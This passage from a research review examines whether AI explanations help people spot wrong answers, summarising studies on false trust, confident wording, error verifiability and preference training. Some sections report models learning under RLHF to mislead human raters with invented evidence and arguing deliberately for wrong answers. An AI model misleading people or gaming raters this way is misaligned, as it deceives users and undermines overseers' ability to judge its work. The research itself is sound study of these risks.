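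Predictors that use only wording do much worse on some subjects. In *CoRA* (2026), combined surface features of the reasoning often had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on medical and science questions. They did better on maths, with 0.59 and 0.74 for two differently trained versions of Qwen2.5.

Xiao and colleagues also found little sign that a model has special knowledge of its own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama was 77.6% accurate and Qwen was 78.2% accurate. However, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that such comparisons can be distorted when two models fail on mostly the same questions. A predictor built on one model can then use that model's difficulties to predict the other's, and it may match the other model's predictions about itself even if that model has some private information.

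Trained predictors are also harder to interpret. A logistic regression shows how much each property contributed to a prediction, so a user can notice if the prediction depends mostly on length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses logistic regression for its interpretability when combining 30 features of reasoning traces, and gradient boosting for comparison. Xiao and colleagues' predictor returns only a probability. Their tests show which information helps on average, but not why a particular answer gets 40%. The reason could be a factual error, wording that resembles earlier mistakes, or the answering model's frequent failures on that kind of question. A user could look up a doubtful fact, but if the model often fails on that kind of question, it would make more sense to ask a different model.

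## What readers infer from the same explanations

Someone reading a single explanation has to guess which features accompany errors, whereas a statistical predictor can learn this from thousands of labelled answers. The reader may also never find out whether earlier guesses were right. Quiz players tended to follow the AI when its explanation contained quotation marks, although these did little to predict a correct answer. Several experiments have measured how well readers judge an AI's answers when they have little besides the explanation to rely on.

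### Exam problems that readers could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates each saw DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were correct. Participants had some background in science but could rarely check the answers themselves. They earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

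The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation: R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the arguments. Because half of the answers were wrong, we can calculate from the published accuracy figures how many wrong answers each group caught.

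| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 42.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.9% | 44.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

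The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. Another table in their paper gives slightly different figures, apparently because it includes a few more responses. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but by their own measure it was highest when people saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge, though participants in all five groups had limited knowledge.

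Their description of traces as "persuasive but not informative" doesn't fit these figures well either. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, though it didn't help people catch errors. Only the two-sided arguments came with a noticeably higher catch rate, and that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with either the trace or the two-sided arguments, but even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about −3 to 17 points.

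Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers whose explanations they found helpful and 36% of the others. The published percentages imply that they found the explanation helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of only about 0.56. Finding an explanation helpful strongly influenced whether people accepted the answer, but it was only weakly related, if at all, to whether the answer was right.

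How helpful people found an explanation was also a poor guide to its faithfulness. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the trace 56.5% of the time, although R1 produced the trace while working out its answer and DeepSeek V3 wrote the argument afterwards.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with the answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last column is the average for right and wrong AI answers.

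| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first two rows, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

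Kim and colleagues correctly conclude that explanations increase over-reliance, but the explanations also made people slightly more accurate overall. They raised accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong, so they would help on balance whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people reacted in the same way, explanations would raise their accuracy from 58% to 66%, which is still below the 80% they would score by accepting every answer. An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions just by making them more likely to accept the AI's answers, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

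Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Spotting the contradictions took no special knowledge, but people still agreed with these explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations of wrong answers. The researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves, so some of that difference may come from the three questions involved rather than the contradictions.

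*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning, also found that higher trust and agreement were associated with detecting fewer errors. Trust may make people less likely to notice errors, but people who miss an error also have less reason for distrust.

Most of the 308 participants didn't use the sources as evidence, since 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. People chose whether to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference, and even those who opened one usually ended up with the AI's wrong answer.

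### Longer explanations and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, and the questions came from academic exams and trivia quizzes. People's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 compared with 0.75 to 0.78.

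Readers may not be to blame for the gap, because they never saw those probabilities and the explanations may not have conveyed them. To measure how well readers use the signals in a text, a study would have to compare their judgments with those of a predictor that sees only the same text.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". This wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answer. People were also more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. But the long explanations, which typically added 55 to 106 words, did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement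 of certainty.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Readers could therefore use the information in the model's probability when the text conveyed it.

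It didn't help them answer the exam questions, though. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, and most participants knew little about the subjects. Across the exam experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

### A study in which explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. All the groups saw the same kind of AI answer, which was right six times out of ten, but each group got different supporting information. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations.

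| Shown with the answer | Students' accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. Greater compliance alone can't explain both. These students were also the only group to score above the AI's own 60%.

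The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. In a larger study with similar puzzles, students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, although the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

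These results may differ because some explanations were easier for readers to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each claim with the passage. Someone who reads that skin contains more water than lungs needs a source to check it. Checking a claim about a visual puzzle means translating words back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is an extra burden.

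The explanations also differed in what they covered. For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of every answer option. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the option it considered best. A description of all the options is much more useful to a student who doubts the AI's choice than a defence of one. Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer may have worked similarly. The contrastiveness score that helped people judge explanations of images may have too, since it measures how well an explanation rules out the alternatives.

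This account is plausible but untested. Cohen and colleagues' two tasks also used different models and explanations of different quality. The expert explanations also covered every LSAT option but helped much less, though it is unclear whether students saw all of them. A direct test would give people the same questions and AI answers, and vary only whether the explanation defends one option or compares them all.

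Explanations also can do little to help readers who can already judge the answer, which may be why one group of students did slightly worse with explanations than without them.

### Scoring explanations by the errors they expose

Those students took part in the study by Zhu and colleagues, who wanted a measure of how well explanations help people judge answers. They call this property error verifiability. Plain accuracy would reward a rater for accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Their measure instead gives equal weight to the four groups of answers described earlier. A rater judges the answers with explanations, and the score is the average accuracy across the groups:

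balanced verifiability = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) ÷ 4,

where

- *v*₁ covers wrong answers that the rater accepted without an explanation
- *v*₂ covers wrong answers that the rater rejected without one
- *v*₃ covers right answers that the rater rejected without one
- *v*₄ covers right answers that the rater accepted without one.

A rater who accepts every answer gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5. A rater who ignores the explanations and repeats the earlier verdicts gets 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is also 0.5. To score higher, a rater has to correct some earlier mistakes without introducing as many new ones. The score doesn't completely isolate the effect of the explanation, because a different and more capable rater could correct those mistakes without reading any explanation.

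In the human part of the study, nineteen undergraduates each judged answers to competition-level maths problems, eight with explanations and eight without. Their accuracy was 0.809 with explanations and 0.836 without, or about 123 and 127 correct judgements out of 152 in each condition. A difference of four judgements could easily be chance, so the result is best read as no sign that explanations helped.

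All the other results come from three small models acting as raters: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They agreed moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5 when both groups saw the explanations.

More accurate models often had lower explanation scores. On school maths problems, OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and its explanations scored 0.76, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. When raters read the explanations for wrong answers they had accepted without one, they caught 47% of OLMo2-7B's errors but only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90% of competition maths problems and had the highest explanation score on them, 0.83.

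This may be due to the difficulty of the problems rather than to stronger models writing more misleading explanations. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain are probably on harder problems, where errors are harder to see however the model explains itself. Some of DeepSeek-V3's few recorded errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. A fairer comparison would use wrong answers to equally difficult problems. Whatever the cause, readers are less likely to notice from the explanation when a strong model is wrong.

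### What preference training does to the signals

Preference training is a likely reason explanations become more convincing without becoming more informative. Human or model graders compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce more responses like the ones the graders preferred. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in AI research papers, raters and the reward models trained to imitate them favour long responses, lists, bold text and agreement with the user, and training can amplify such features.

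Training on raters' preferences can make a feature lose its value as a cue even if the model's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and well-organised explanations accompany 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Raters prefer good organisation, so training raises these figures to 95% and 90%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a well-organised explanation | 480 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
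| Wrong answers with a well-organised explanation | 160 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Chance that a well-organised answer is right | 75% | 61% |
| AUROC of good organisation | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Every explanation is now at least as well organised as before, but a reader who still accepts the well-organised answers will accept 360 wrong ones instead of 160. The raters had good reason to like good organisation, because it was a useful sign of a correct answer until training rewarded it directly.

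Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. They compared each model's explanations just before preference training, when it had learned only to imitate example responses, with those just after. The most striking case was Tulu on school maths, where raters' success at catching hard-to-spot errors fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suggest that more fluent explanations hid the cues to errors.

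Their full results are more mixed. These are averages over both models and four sets of questions:

| Answers | Raters' accuracy before | Raters' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted without an explanation | 0.554 | 0.517 |
| Wrong, rejected without an explanation | 0.904 | 0.864 |
| Right, rejected without an explanation | 0.512 | 0.625 |
| Right, accepted without an explanation | 0.878 | 0.895 |
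| Balanced verifiability | 0.712 | 0.725 |

Raters accepted more answers of every kind after the models went through preference training. Raters became less accurate on the hard-to-spot wrong answers in six of the eight comparisons, and on the other wrong answers in all eight. But they also stopped rejecting many right answers, and their overall score fell only on school maths. The explanations had become more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, so errors were harder to catch even though raters' overall ability to judge answers was, if anything, slightly better. The models had also become more accurate, which may have made their remaining mistakes harder to spot.

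Zhu and colleagues rewrote models' least confident explanations to sound uncertain, but this restored little of the lost signal. Hedging every explanation usually worked as well as hedging selected ones, because the models' confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong. Uncertain wording did help in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, who chose questions on which model confidence varied widely and separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

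Outside information raised balanced verifiability on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim, and a rewritten explanation included visible notes on those that were false or unverifiable. Such notes require a stronger model or another reliable source to check the claims.

The evidence that preference training misleads people, as opposed to model raters, is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model with a reward based on human judgements. People had three minutes to decide whether its answers about a long passage were right. They accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after, while its accuracy barely changed. Participants' feedback suggested that the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and argued consistently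 for false conclusions. If so, it had learned to imitate grounding and coherence, two of the properties readers would most want to rely on.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and the model prone to exploiting the reward. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is not reliable evidence of the effect's size.

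People do respond to assertive arguments for wrong answers when a model makes them deliberately. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader chatted with people taking a two-option quiz, arguing for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when urged to | Chose the wrong answer when urged to |
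|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Claude's advantage was about 3 points when arguing for the truth and 10 when arguing against it, though the first case left less room for improvement. The researchers' analysis of the texts suggests that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. Conviction helps a reader identify correct answers only if it is rarer in arguments for wrong ones, and a model can express it on request for either side.

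Signals can also weaken when training rewards correctness rather than what people prefer. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) used preference training with pairs in which the preferred response was the correct one. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work. Afterwards, two versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. Similarly, the stated confidence of Finlay and colleagues' models was almost uninformative after training that rewarded only correct answers, but it was a good predictor on similar problems when the rewards also covered confidence. Training that raises accuracy can therefore weaken or strengthen a warning sign, depending on whether the reward encourages the model to keep it.
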